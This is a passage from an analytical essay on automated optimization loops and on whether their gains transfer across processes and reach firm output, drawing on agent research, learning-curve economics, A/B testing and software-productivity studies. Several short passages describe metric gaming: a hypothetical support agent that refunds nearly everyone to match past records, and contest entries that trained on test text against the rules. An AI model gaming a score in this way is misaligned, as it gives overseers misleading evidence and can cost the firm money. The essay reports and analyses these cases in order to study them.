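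The usual protection is to test the winner once on held-out cases. In the classification experiment, the best harness scored 56.7 percent on the search tasks, while the selected harness scored 48.6 percent on held-out ones. Some of that gap may be because the held-out cases were harder, and the selected harness still beat every hand-designed one. For TerminalBench-2, Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, because splitting such a small set would have weakened the search. They checked the code for copied answers, but this can't detect a harness that merely suits those 89 tasks. The lead of one and a half tasks may therefore be partly due to selection.

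### A higher score without a better process

A metric that leaves out something the firm cares about is a bigger problem than chance, because a change can raise the score without helping the firm. If employees settled most of the old complaints with a refund, for example, the retailer's loop might produce an agent that refunds nearly everyone. That agent would match the records more often but cost the firm a lot of money.

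Testing on held-out cases would not prevent this, because a different set of past complaints would reward the same behaviour. The firm needs a different measurement, such as the total cost of refunds or the share of customers who come back.

In Parameter Golf, a 2026 contest run by OpenAI, contestants trained very small language models and competed on validation loss. One participant's page, *Parameter Golf*, records that the lowest scores came from entries that trained repeatedly on the test text during the test, which the rules forbade. This improved their scores without making the models better. The organizers closed those entries. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* explains that staff reproduced every record submission, and that the wide use of coding agents made reviewing and scoring harder. Although a computer calculated the scores, checking them took skilled people's time.

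Autoresearch prevents the crudest cheating by locking the file that computes the score. But the score is the loss after five minutes on a particular chip, which is a narrower measure than how good the training procedure is. SkyPilot's agent improved its score by halving the batch size, which fits more training steps into the five minutes, and it rejected deeper models because they couldn't finish enough steps. One setting that sometimes won on the slower chips consistently lost on the faster ones. Karpathy's 11 percent is more convincing than the falls in validation loss because he measured it on a larger model and with a different test.

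Even careful metrics for the same process can rank results differently. On *nanochat*'s leaderboard, the 5 February record had a slightly worse validation loss than the 2 February record but a better CORE score. A loop that scored only validation loss might have rejected the change.

### Slower trials

All these experiments use processes that a computer can score easily, usually within minutes. The people who ran them also had some reason to publish. Red Hat and SkyPilot were demonstrating their own products, and a firm whose loop found nothing has little reason to announce it. METR raises the same concern about the speedrun, where failed attempts go unrecorded and nobody disclosed how much computing the agents used. The success rates in the first table are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how often an average loop succeeds.

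Testing a whole agent already takes far more than five minutes on one chip, because each candidate has to work through dozens of tasks. *HERO* (2026), a paper on improving prompts, re-ran Meta-Harness for comparison, but the budget allowed only 4 to 11 rounds of three candidates each.

Many business processes are slower still. SkyPilot's agent finished its 200 most productive experiments in a little over two hours. If the retailer had to watch a week of sales to judge each new pricing rule, 200 trials in a row would take nearly four years. It could finish in about three months by dividing its customers into 16 groups and testing a different rule on each, but chance variation in each group's results would be about four times as large. That would make small improvements harder to detect, and most of the improvements in these experiments were small.

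## Experiments and factory records on transfer between processes

A retailer that needs four years to run 200 pricing trials would save a lot of time if it could borrow from loops that have already run. It could copy a finding, such as a rule that worked for another product (level transfer). Or it could reuse an agent and a procedure that have become good at finding changes, hoping to make faster progress on prices (rate transfer).

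Researchers can easily test level transfer by moving a finished change to a new process and measuring performance once. To test rate transfer, they have to start an experienced and an inexperienced improver on the same new process, allow both the same number of attempts, and compare their gains. Nearly all the published experiments test level transfer.

### The same process at a larger scale

According to the newsletter article *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, Karpathy's agent found its changes on a 12-layer model, and a 24-layer model then trained 11 percent faster with them. Several of the changes fixed obvious omissions. The attention mechanism, which determines how much weight the model puts on each earlier word, lacked a multiplier and so spread that weight too widely. One group of the model's parameters had no regularization, a standard protection against overfitting. Such omissions probably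 harm models of any size, which may be why the changes carried over so well. But the 11 percent is for all 20 changes together, so some of them may have had no effect on the larger model.

Changes that suit the length of a trial carry over less well to longer runs. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) extended autoresearch to nine objectives, such as a smaller model or a shorter training time at a fixed quality. The agents searched for improvements using ten-minute training runs. Chen and colleagues then trained six of the winning programs from scratch for an hour, alongside the original program. All six were ahead of the original after 30 minutes but behind it after 60. At 30 minutes, the best had reached a validation loss that the original needed about 48 minutes and nearly twice as much text to reach.

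Chen and colleagues blame the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The agents had found schedules that shrink the steps almost to nothing before the half-hour mark. This works well in a short run but wastes the rest of a long one. The programs also contained real improvements, since their lead lasted several times longer than the original trials, but the ten-minute score could not distinguish those improvements from changes that only suited a ten-minute run.

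A change can even have the opposite effect in a new setting. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tested about a hundred ideas for an image-recognition model, first on a small dataset and then on harder ones with a larger model. Mixup, a technique that blends training images together, lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on the small dataset and raised it by 0.77 points on the next dataset. The effects of two other training choices also reversed. The dataset and the model changed at the same time, so we can't tell which caused the reversals. The agent carried its old settings over and retested them only after a person prompted it.

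Changes designed by people show a similar pattern. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested published changes to the transformer, the standard design for language models. Seven changes that had helped a model with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) also helped one with 3 billion, and two harmful changes stayed harmful. But the ranking was very different at the larger size, where the most helpful change was one that had ranked seventh on the smaller model. The agreement about direction is also a little weaker than it looks, because each method had only one training run at the larger size, and an unlucky baseline run would have made all seven changes look good.

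Rankings transferred somewhat better in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to search for recipes for selecting training data. The two best recipes were also the two best on a model with 7 billion parameters. But another recipe, which scored nearly 6 points below the best on the small model, came within 0.2 points of it on the large one.

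Small trials therefore seem fairly good at showing whether a change helps, but poor at showing how much it helps. A loop that tries many changes at small scale and keeps only the winner will often discard a change that would have worked better at full scale.

These increases in scale are also modest. Where the sources give parameter counts, none is more than fivefold. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) notes that most public experiments on automated AI research use models of about 124 million parameters, and that the results don't obviously carry over to the largest models, where a single trial can take weeks. A laboratory checking a finding at that scale could run very few trials.

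### The same process with a different model

Firms replace their language models often, so it matters whether an optimized harness still works with the next one. Lee and colleagues tested this with their lookup method for olympiad mathematics. On four models that the loop had never used during its search, the method raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average over having no lookup, which is more than the 3 points it gained on the original model. (The paper's headline figure of 4.7 points "across five held-out models" includes the original one.)

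Most of that gain came from looking things up at all. The optimized method beat a standard keyword search by only about 1.2 points on the four new models, and on one of them, a different off-the-shelf search method beat the optimized one by 2.2 points. This level transfer looks reliable but small.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that improvers carry over less reliably between models. They compared several research harnesses, which are procedures for organizing an agent's experiments, on the same nine objectives. With Claude Opus 5 as the underlying model, a harness called AutoScientists ranked first among the six that use a language model, but with GPT-6 Astra it ranked fifth. With GPT-6 it also stopped after about 30 of its 100 permitted experiments on average, so part of the drop may come from a poor stopping rule. People designed AutoScientists, so this doesn't test whether improvements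 that a loop makes itself carry over. But a firm that had tuned its improver for one model should probably expect to retune it for the next.

### Related tasks

Lee and colleagues optimized their harness on three text-classification datasets, covering criminal charges, diseases and chemical reactions, where it beat the hand-designed ACE by 7.7 points. On nine other datasets, covering subjects such as product reviews, news and bank customers' questions, it averaged 73.1 percent to ACE's 70.2, so a little over a third of its lead carried over. The results varied a lot, with the harness beating ACE by 12 points or more on two of the nine datasets and losing by 7 points on another.

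Transfer was worse on software tasks. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Meta-Harness on 100 programming tasks, then tested the resulting harness on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks from different projects. The harness gained 2.0 points on the tasks used to develop it, but on DeepSWE the agent's success rate fell from 73.2 to 69.0 percent.

The new harness from Meta-Harness fixed many failures but broke even more successes. An agent that solves 73 percent of its tasks has about 2.7 successes for every failure, so a change improves it only if it fixes failures at more than 2.7 times the rate at which it breaks successes. This threshold rises with the success rate, so importing changes from elsewhere is riskier the better a process already works. The harness fixed 47 percent of the failures and broke 23 percent of the successes, a ratio of about two. Some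 of these results would have changed anyway, since an agent doesn't always solve the same task twice.

Xia and colleagues propose a method that avoids much of the damage. It compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and writes a rule consisting of a piece of advice and a trigger that determines when the advice applies. It then replays the rule on records of other tasks, and discards it if it would apply almost everywhere or more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. A separate reviewer rejects rules that depend on the answer to the original task.

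The surviving rules raised the success rate on DeepSWE to 76.4 percent. In one instance, the agent followed a rule to recheck the requirements after its own tests had passed. It found a case it hadn't tested, wrote the missing test and fixed the fault.

To find out what transferred, Xia and colleagues kept the triggers but replaced the advice to check again with a specific correction. The success rate dropped to 65.5 percent, well below that of the unmodified harness. So advice about how to check one's work seems to transfer between projects, while ready-made corrections do harm. The retailer's rule of checking an answer against the order record might transfer, but a rule that orders a refund for any parcel five days late probably wouldn't.

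The 3.2-point gain on DeepSWE has a 95 percent interval from −2.4 to 8.8, so it could be luck. The 4.1-point loss for Meta-Harness comes from the same tasks and number of runs, so it is probably no more certain. Xia and colleagues' full set of comparisons, which covers three models with two harnesses each on two benchmarks, is better evidence of a gain. All twelve results were positive, with an average gain of 3.5 points. But the researchers also used DeepSWE to compare versions of their method, so the design may suit that benchmark unusually well.

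The gain also depended on having enough varied practice. With rules from only 25 or 50 tasks, the agent did worse than with no rules. With 75 tasks it gained 1.2 points, and with 100 it gained 3.2. Transfer may therefore harm a firm with only a few loops but benefit one with many, which is a modest argument for large portfolios.

### A new objective for the same program

A loop can also start from another loop's finished product. Chen and colleagues took a program that one search had made small and ran a second search to reduce its computing per token. Computing fell by a third, and the model stayed as small as before. In another pair of searches, the second aimed to shorten training time and undid part of the earlier saving by making the model a quarter larger. Gains from different loops can therefore accumulate in one product if they don't conflict.

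The experiment doesn't show that one search sped up the next, because it has no matched control, a second search that starts from the original program with the same budget. The paper's main results offer a rough substitute. The search that began from the small model cut the time to reach the required quality to 450 seconds, while the language-model harnesses that used Claude Opus 5 and began from the original program reached between 210 and 270 seconds. Budgets and constraints may have differed, so this doesn't show that the inherited program hindered the search, but nothing here suggests that it helped.

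Chen and colleagues also collected the ideas from all nine objectives into a library and let an agent use it in a new search for the best model quality after an hour of training. The resulting program lowered the validation loss from 0.9295 to 0.9112 with a model of the same size. This fits the pattern in the software experiments, because the agent could adapt the ideas and drop those that didn't suit a longer run. Measuring how much the borrowed ideas contributed would again require a search without the library.

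### An improver that changes domain

The best test of rate transfer comes from research on agents that rewrite themselves. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced a coding agent that edits its own code. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, has some of them write modified copies of themselves, and scores the copies on programming tasks. A less successful version can stay in the archive and later produce good descendants.

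An agent that rewrites its own code should get better at it as its programming improves, since rewriting itself is a programming task. Getting better at a task that doesn't involve code, such as reviewing papers, doesn't make it better at editing software.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which proposes changes. The meta agent may edit both the task agent and itself. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people determined what the agent should work on next.

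Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents for 100 rounds on two tasks: predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and designing the rewards that train a simulated robot. They then moved the agents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, for 50 rounds. For this task they froze the meta agent, so that it could improve the grader but not itself. The table gives the median gain in accuracy on test problems across five runs.

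| What moved to the new task | Gain after 50 rounds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (both parts new) | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Experienced task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Experienced meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both parts of the hyperagent | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |
| Agent from a Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the first two tasks | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

The experiment is well designed. The third row separates the effect of the improver from the effect of what it had produced, and nearly all the benefit came from the improver. Experience alone wasn't enough, since the older system in the last row had also practised on both tasks and learned nothing that helped with grading.

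The size of the effect is harder to interpret because every agent began with a score at or near zero. The new task agent scored zero because it didn't give its grades in the required format, a much smaller fault than being unable to grade. An improver that fixed the format could raise the score a lot in one step. An existing human-designed grader scores 0.67 on the same test, so the experienced improvers got most of the way to ordinary good performance.

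The advantage also faded in a longer test, in which Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep editing themselves for 200 rounds. Experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and new ones 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The new agents had apparently discovered most of what the experienced ones started with. On this evidence, practice in two domains gave a head start in a third. The growth models need rate transfer, which would keep the improver ahead for longer or let it go further.

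This is partly because the meta agents had learned to write code that recorded scores across rounds and to keep notes on which versions worked and why. These habits are useful in any domain, but an agent only has to learn them once. The proposer in Meta-Harness starts with a complete record of earlier attempts, so a firm that uses a good modern harness may already have most of this benefit before its first loop runs.

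In a final test, an experienced meta agent started from the existing grader, and the result scored 0.70. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. This test is more relevant to a firm whose processes already work, but the gain is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues report no run in which a new meta agent started from the same grader, so we can't say how much of the gain came from experience.

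The experiment also tested transfer in only one direction, while the two-process model requires it in both. Nobody checked whether practice in grading mathematics would speed up work on paper review or robots. The underlying language model also stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

Other successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine add little on this point because, according to Zhang and colleagues, they improve mainly within coding. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task.

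### Training a model in one field

All these experiments leave the language model unchanged. Developers can also train a model in one field and test it in others. They often train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Mathematics and code are the usual training fields because a program can check the answers.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry the gains over to other fields. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Reinforcement learning improved its performance in other fields too, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it lose general skills. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning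 from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found that performance in mathematics, code and science improved with training in other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables mostly needed training of their own. Cheng and colleagues suggest the difference depends on how much of each field the model had seen before reinforcement learning.

Both papers measured scores after training, so they concern level transfer. They are more relevant to laboratories that build general models than to firms that run loops, because a firm's loop usually edits instructions or code rather than the model. They do suggest that narrow training helps most in fields where a model is already partly competent, which would exclude many of the unusual internal procedures that firms spend money on.

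### Combining findings that work alone

If a firm copies improvements between its loops, some agents will end up with many borrowed parts. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about this. The experiments used soft prompts, short blocks of learned numbers placed in front of a model's input. Each block taught a small model one simple operation, such as moving the first digit of a number to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. Nearly all the blocks worked well alone.

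When the model had to apply two operations in one call, average accuracy did not exceed 7.6 percent in any of the seven setups. When it applied one operation, wrote down the result and applied the other in a separate call, accuracy was between 88 and 100 percent.

Training blocks together helped, but only when they worked with the partners they had trained with. In one model, such pairs reached 98 percent accuracy. Replacing the partner with another block that performed the same operation and scored at least 90 percent alone reduced accuracy to about 13 percent.

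Soft prompts on models of up to 7 billion parameters are very different from an agent's written instructions, and the same paper's results for text were milder. When the largest of these models read the operations as documents with worked examples, combining two in one call worked about as well as separate calls for 17 of 29 pairs. This was true of 16 of the 18 pairs that edited different fields of a record. Most of the problems came when two operations edited the same field.

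This suggests that loops in a portfolio can safely pass each other finished results, as the complaints agent might pass a refund decision to the agent that handles returns. Pasting the instructions from five loops into one agent is riskier, even if each instruction has passed its own test. Somebody has to test the combination, and 20 instructions make 190 pairs to consider.

### What factories learned from each other

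Manufacturing has a much longer record of transfer. Economists have studied *learning curves*, which show how the cost of a unit falls as a producer gains experience. A simple version that allows for transfer is

unit cost = c × (own output so far + θ × others' output so far)^(−b)

where c is a constant, b is the speed of learning and θ (theta) is the value of other producers' experience relative to one's own. If θ is zero, nothing passes between producers. If it is one, experience is worth the same wherever it arises.

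Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of memory chips. Each doubling of experience cut costs by about 20 percent on average, which corresponds to a b of 0.32. A firm learned about three times as much from a chip of its own as from a chip made by another firm, so θ was about a third. At that rate, a firm that makes a tenth of the world's chips gets three quarters of its effective experience from its rivals. Experience passed between countries as easily as within them, but little of it passed from one generation of chips to the next.

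Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, examined the labour hours used to build Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed lost roughly 40 percent of its accumulated experience each year, and only part of what it had learned carried over when it introduced a new version of the aircraft.

Transfer was nearly complete in the closest case, between two shifts at one car assembly plant. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed the plant through the start of production. Defects per car fell by about 70 percent in the first eight weeks. When a second shift started, its workers were new to the job, but its defect rate was close to the first shift's rate by then. The researchers concluded that most of the knowledge was in the plant's equipment and procedures, and rather little was in individual workers.

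A loop similarly stores what it learns in a file, which another team can copy at no cost. Copying between identical processes should therefore work at least as well as it did between shifts. Knowledge stored in a file also doesn't fade over time, although a new language model can make old instructions obsolete. The factory estimates are therefore probably too low for identical software processes.

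The factory records are more informative about transfer between different products. Chip makers learned little from one generation to the next, even though the same firms, and often the same engineers, made both. Much of what they had learned didn't apply to the new chip, and free copying doesn't help with that. Similarly, in the programming experiments, corrections from one project did harm in another. Transfer between firms is an intermediate case. A rival could copy a good pricing rule in seconds if it got hold of the file, but a firm that regards its loops as a competitive advantage will try to keep them secret.

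All three studies measure level transfer, in which experience from elsewhere moves a producer further along its learning curve. Each later improvement then takes more additional output. None of the studies estimates rate transfer, in which progress at one factory would raise b at another, making its learning curve steeper.

### Filled and empty cells

| Distance | Level transfer | Rate transfer |
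|---|---|---|
| Same process, larger scale | Usually positive, but rankings change and some effects reverse | No test |
| Same process, different model | Positive and small | No test of a loop's own progress |
| Related task | Mixed, from clear gains to a probable loss | No test with a matched control |
| Unrelated domain | Mixed for trained models, little for agents' task code | One test, with a strong head start and no significant lead after 200 rounds |
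| Factories | Nearly full between shifts, about a third between firms, weak between chip generations | No estimate |

The results in the left-hand column are enough to support a rough rule that findings carry over well between near copies of a process and badly between different ones, and that general advice carries over better than specific corrections. Economies contain many near copies. Thousands of retailers, for example, answer the same sort of complaint. Level transfer could therefore spread a good finding quickly and make loops worthwhile in small firms that couldn't afford to search for themselves.

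The right-hand column, which contains the quantities that determine whether growth accelerates, is nearly empty. No experiment here measures those quantities for ordinary business processes, and *Data-Driven Automation* assumes how much data from one task helps another. The hyperagents test makes rate transfer between unrelated domains plausible, at least for a while. The expectation that a portfolio of business loops will accelerate this way therefore rests on one experiment. It had five runs per condition, and the agents that started with nothing had nearly caught up by the end.

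## Field studies of firms that improve many processes

A firm can profit from many loops even if none of them speeds up another, as long as the local gains reach its output. To see how much of those gains reaches output, we need to measure both the improved process and something larger that depends on it. Google has published one such pair of measurements.

### A faster kernel and a shorter training run

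AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built by Google DeepMind, runs optimization loops on computer programs. Engineers applied it to a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. The kernel splits each large multiplication into tiles, and the agent rewrote the rule that chooses their size. The engineers collected real input shapes from the kernel's users, ran the search on half of the shapes and tested the result on the other half. According to the technical paper, *AlphaEvolve*, the new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the rule experts had written and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

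Low coverage alone, rather than poor pass-through, could explain the drop from 23 percent to 1 percent. If "23 percent faster" means that the kernel does 23 percent more work per second, its running time falls by 18.7 percent. Total training time would then fall by 1 percent if the kernel took up 5.3 percent of that time and none of the saving was lost. If the kernel took up 10 percent, nearly half of the saving was lost, perhaps because chips had to wait for data. The paper doesn't give the kernel's share. It calls the 1 percent a "corresponding" reduction, so the figure may come from a calculation like this one and not from timing whole training runs.

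Further work on the kernel can save at most the kernel's share of training time. Google would need about 69 separate improvements of 1 percent each to halve the training time.

Another of the agent's results covers far more of the company. Google's data centres use a program called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for ranking the available machines that leaves less capacity unusable for this reason. Engineers tested the formula in a simulator and then on recent data that the search hadn't used, before installing it everywhere. Measurements after installation showed that it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, adds that the formula had been in use for over a year.

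This is better evidence than the training figure because the engineers measured the effect across the whole fleet after the change, but it is still a one-time gain.

A third case shows how a real local improvement can add nothing. The agent removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, but design software that runs later in the process independently caught the same fault. The finished chip would probably have had the improvement anyway, and no score computed on the circuit alone could have shown this.

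Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), lists many more local gains. In Spanner, Google's database, the agent reduced the extra data written to storage per request by 20 percent. Its suggestions for compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions, reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9 percent. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The update lists only successes and gives no new figure for Google's computing as a whole.

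One entry gives enough detail to estimate how much of a firm's work the improvement covers. FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4 percent and saved over 15,000 kilometres a year. The routes must therefore have totalled about 145,000 kilometres a year, roughly what one or two long-distance lorries drive. The improvement is large for a problem that people had already optimized heavily, but it probably affects a small part of what a logistics company does.

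Setup time also matters for a portfolio of loops, and reports of it differ. In the 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind says its team could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the agent to valid solutions. Both may be right, since a known open problem in mathematics comes with a clear score and many other problems don't. The months of expert work are a better guide for a firm that wants to extend loops to processes nobody has measured.

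### Why the winning tests don't add up

Airbnb, Amazon and Microsoft run large programmes of A/B tests on their websites and products. These programmes are the oldest big portfolios of narrow optimization, and the firms have long been tempted to add up the results of individual tests, as one might add up the entries on a list like Google's.

Adding up the winning results overstates the total gain, even if every test is run honestly, because some changes win by luck, as the retailer's first change to its support agent may have done. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) addresses how to estimate this bias in the total effect of launched features.

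The size of the bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the true effects of a firm's ideas follow a bell curve around zero, so that half of them help and half do harm, and the chance errors in measuring them follow a bell curve too. On average,

true gain of launched changes = measured gain × v / (v + e)

where v is the variance of the true effects (a measure of their spread) and e is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, exactly half of the measured total is real.

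Suppose both spreads are 0.1 percent of sales and the firm runs 1,000 tests. It launches a change when the measured gain is at least 1.96 times the typical error, a common standard for statistical significance. About 83 changes pass, with an average measured gain of 0.26 percent. The measured gains add up to 21.6 percent of sales, but the true total is 10.8 percent. A stricter standard wouldn't change the ratio, since half of the measured gain from the changes that pass would still be luck. More customers per test would help by making the errors smaller.

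*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper published by Amazon, examines how this affects a company that divides money between product groups according to the gains they report. The usual estimates can greatly overstate a group's impact and lead the company to misallocate resources. The paper recommends a Bayesian estimate, which pulls each result towards what the firm knows about the typical idea. This removes the bias if the firm's assumptions about the typical idea are correct, but a firm that is too optimistic about its ideas will still overestimate the total.

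A portfolio of loops has the same problem. Managers who give more computing to the loops with the largest reported gains will favour those with the noisiest metrics. The bias should be small for a kernel, which a computer can time precisely, and large for a pricing rule that the firm judges by a week of sales.

Successful changes can also interact. Suppose a retailer finds that a shorter order form raises sales by 2 percent, and that saving customers' addresses does too. If both work by reducing typing, the two together may raise sales by little more than 2 percent. Changes can reinforce each other as well, but testing them one at a time doesn't show which is happening.

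On a site like Airbnb, customers affect one another too. If a new layout leads one guest to book a flat, a guest with the old layout can no longer book it. The test then records one more booking for the new layout and one fewer for the old, so the measured difference is too large. Customers may also click on a new button because it's new, and a two-week test can't distinguish that temporary effect from a lasting improvement.

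A firm can avoid most of these errors with a held-out group. It keeps, say, 5 percent of customers on the old version for several months while everyone else gets all the launched changes. The difference between the groups at the end is the combined effect of the changes, including how they interact and how much their effects fade. The firm compares the whole bundle once, so it doesn't select among results. Holding out only 5 percent makes the comparison about 2.3 times as noisy as an even split of the same customers. In the example, the typical error would be 0.23 percent, which is small enough to tell a gain of 10.8 percent from one of 21.6 percent.

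Comparison with a held-out group still does not measure the economy's gain. The group's members shop in the same market as everyone else, so competition for the same flats distorts this comparison too. The comparison also counts sales won from rivals as gains.

### From written code to software that people use

Software has the best public record of how individual tasks lead to final output, because developers store each stage of their work on sites such as GitHub. They save small bundles of changes, called commits. They combine commits into a pull request, which colleagues review and may merge into the project. From time to time they publish a finished version, called a release.

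In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI coding tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using such tools undetected. To test the method, they applied it to two tools without AI, whose adoption should have had little effect, and found only small effects.

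The table gives their estimates for agents that work alongside a developer, such as Claude Code, and for all tools combined. The combined column also includes autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and agents that work unattended.

| Output per developer | Agents working alongside | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +187% | 3.9 times |
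| Commits | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +20% | 1.3 times |

Without unattended agents, commits rose by about 140 percent and releases by 30 percent, so releases still grew far less than commits. The usual summary compares the same 30 percent with a 180 percent rise in coding activity. That is slightly unfair, because the 180 percent includes commits by unattended agents, while Demirer and colleagues didn't estimate those agents' effect on releases and so count it as zero.

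The estimate for releases is also the weakest in the table. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of them. The effect builds up gradually, so some of it may have come after the 30 weeks of the study. The data also cover only public projects, while companies keep most of their commercial code private.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of six stages. At each stage, the output of the previous stage combines with the developer's own effort, such as reviewing. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A while the effort at this stage stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor of

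(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and human effort. The researchers chose the values that best fit the results for autocomplete, which only helps with writing code. These were 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, so ρ is −3.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that, the formula predicts 54 percent more files, then 30 percent more commits, and after three further stages 9 percent more releases. These predictions are close to what the researchers measured, which was 36 percent more commits and 10 percent more releases.

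By the same formula, releases would rise by only 9.5 percent if writing code, the first stage, took no effort at all, and autocomplete had already delivered nearly all of that gain. In a portfolio, a loop on the first stage of such a chain could keep finding improvements for years with almost no effect on what customers receive.

But the calibration has only two parameters and assumes that every stage is alike, so Demirer and colleagues treat it as suggestive. And with newer agents that work alongside the developer, files, commits and pull requests rose much more than the formula predicts from the extra lines of code. The researchers think this is because these agents also help with the later stages. If they are right, the weak link is moving towards those later stages, and more of each local gain should reach releases in future.

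After software is released, people still have to use it. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several online stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store more than doubled from their 2023 level, and new apps in Google's Play Store recovered modestly after a long decline.

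Total use of the new apps didn't rise with their number. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores. The share of apps with almost no users rose. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take more than three months to discover good ones, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

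Consumer apps are also an unfavourable test because people have limited time for their phones, so many new apps will mostly compete for the same attention. The study doesn't cover software that organisations write for themselves, such as a hospital's program for its own staff, which could save a lot of work without appearing in any store.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Private companies may do better than volunteers on GitHub, since they can tell everyone to adopt AI tools and then change the way people work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that tried this. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull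 requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later as use accumulated.

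The size of the effect is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give about 14 and 18 percent, though the 18 percent estimate isn't statistically significant. Both probably understate an effect that grows with use, because they treat the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as a general time trend. The main estimate may overstate the effect, because productive people may use AI more.

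Developers don't seem to have responded to the pull request target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and a larger share were new features and bug fixes. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. It is less clear whether the additional bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. On the main estimate, AI accounts for about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests, so each of those 14 cost about $61 in Claude Code alone. That's cheap compared with an engineer's time, if the extra pull requests are worth having.

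Review changed more than anything else. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received a written review comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. People still approved about half of all pull requests without comment, but because there were so many more pull requests, the typical reviewer gave roughly twice as many of these silent approvals.

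So far this doesn't seem to have caused obvious damage. The company had to reverse about the same share of changes as before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these short-term signs would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain in two years, or a rare fault that causes an outage. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar relaxation in open-source projects, where people closed most pull requests made with AI without explicit review.

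He and his colleagues had no data on revenue, customers or releases. Their measurements stop at the fourth of the six stages in the chain that Demirer and colleagues describe. If the same formula applied to this company, 46 percent more pull requests would lead to about 17 percent more releases. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from public projects. The company was also unusually likely to show a gain. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones, and many firms have mostly old code.

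### The share of code that AI writes

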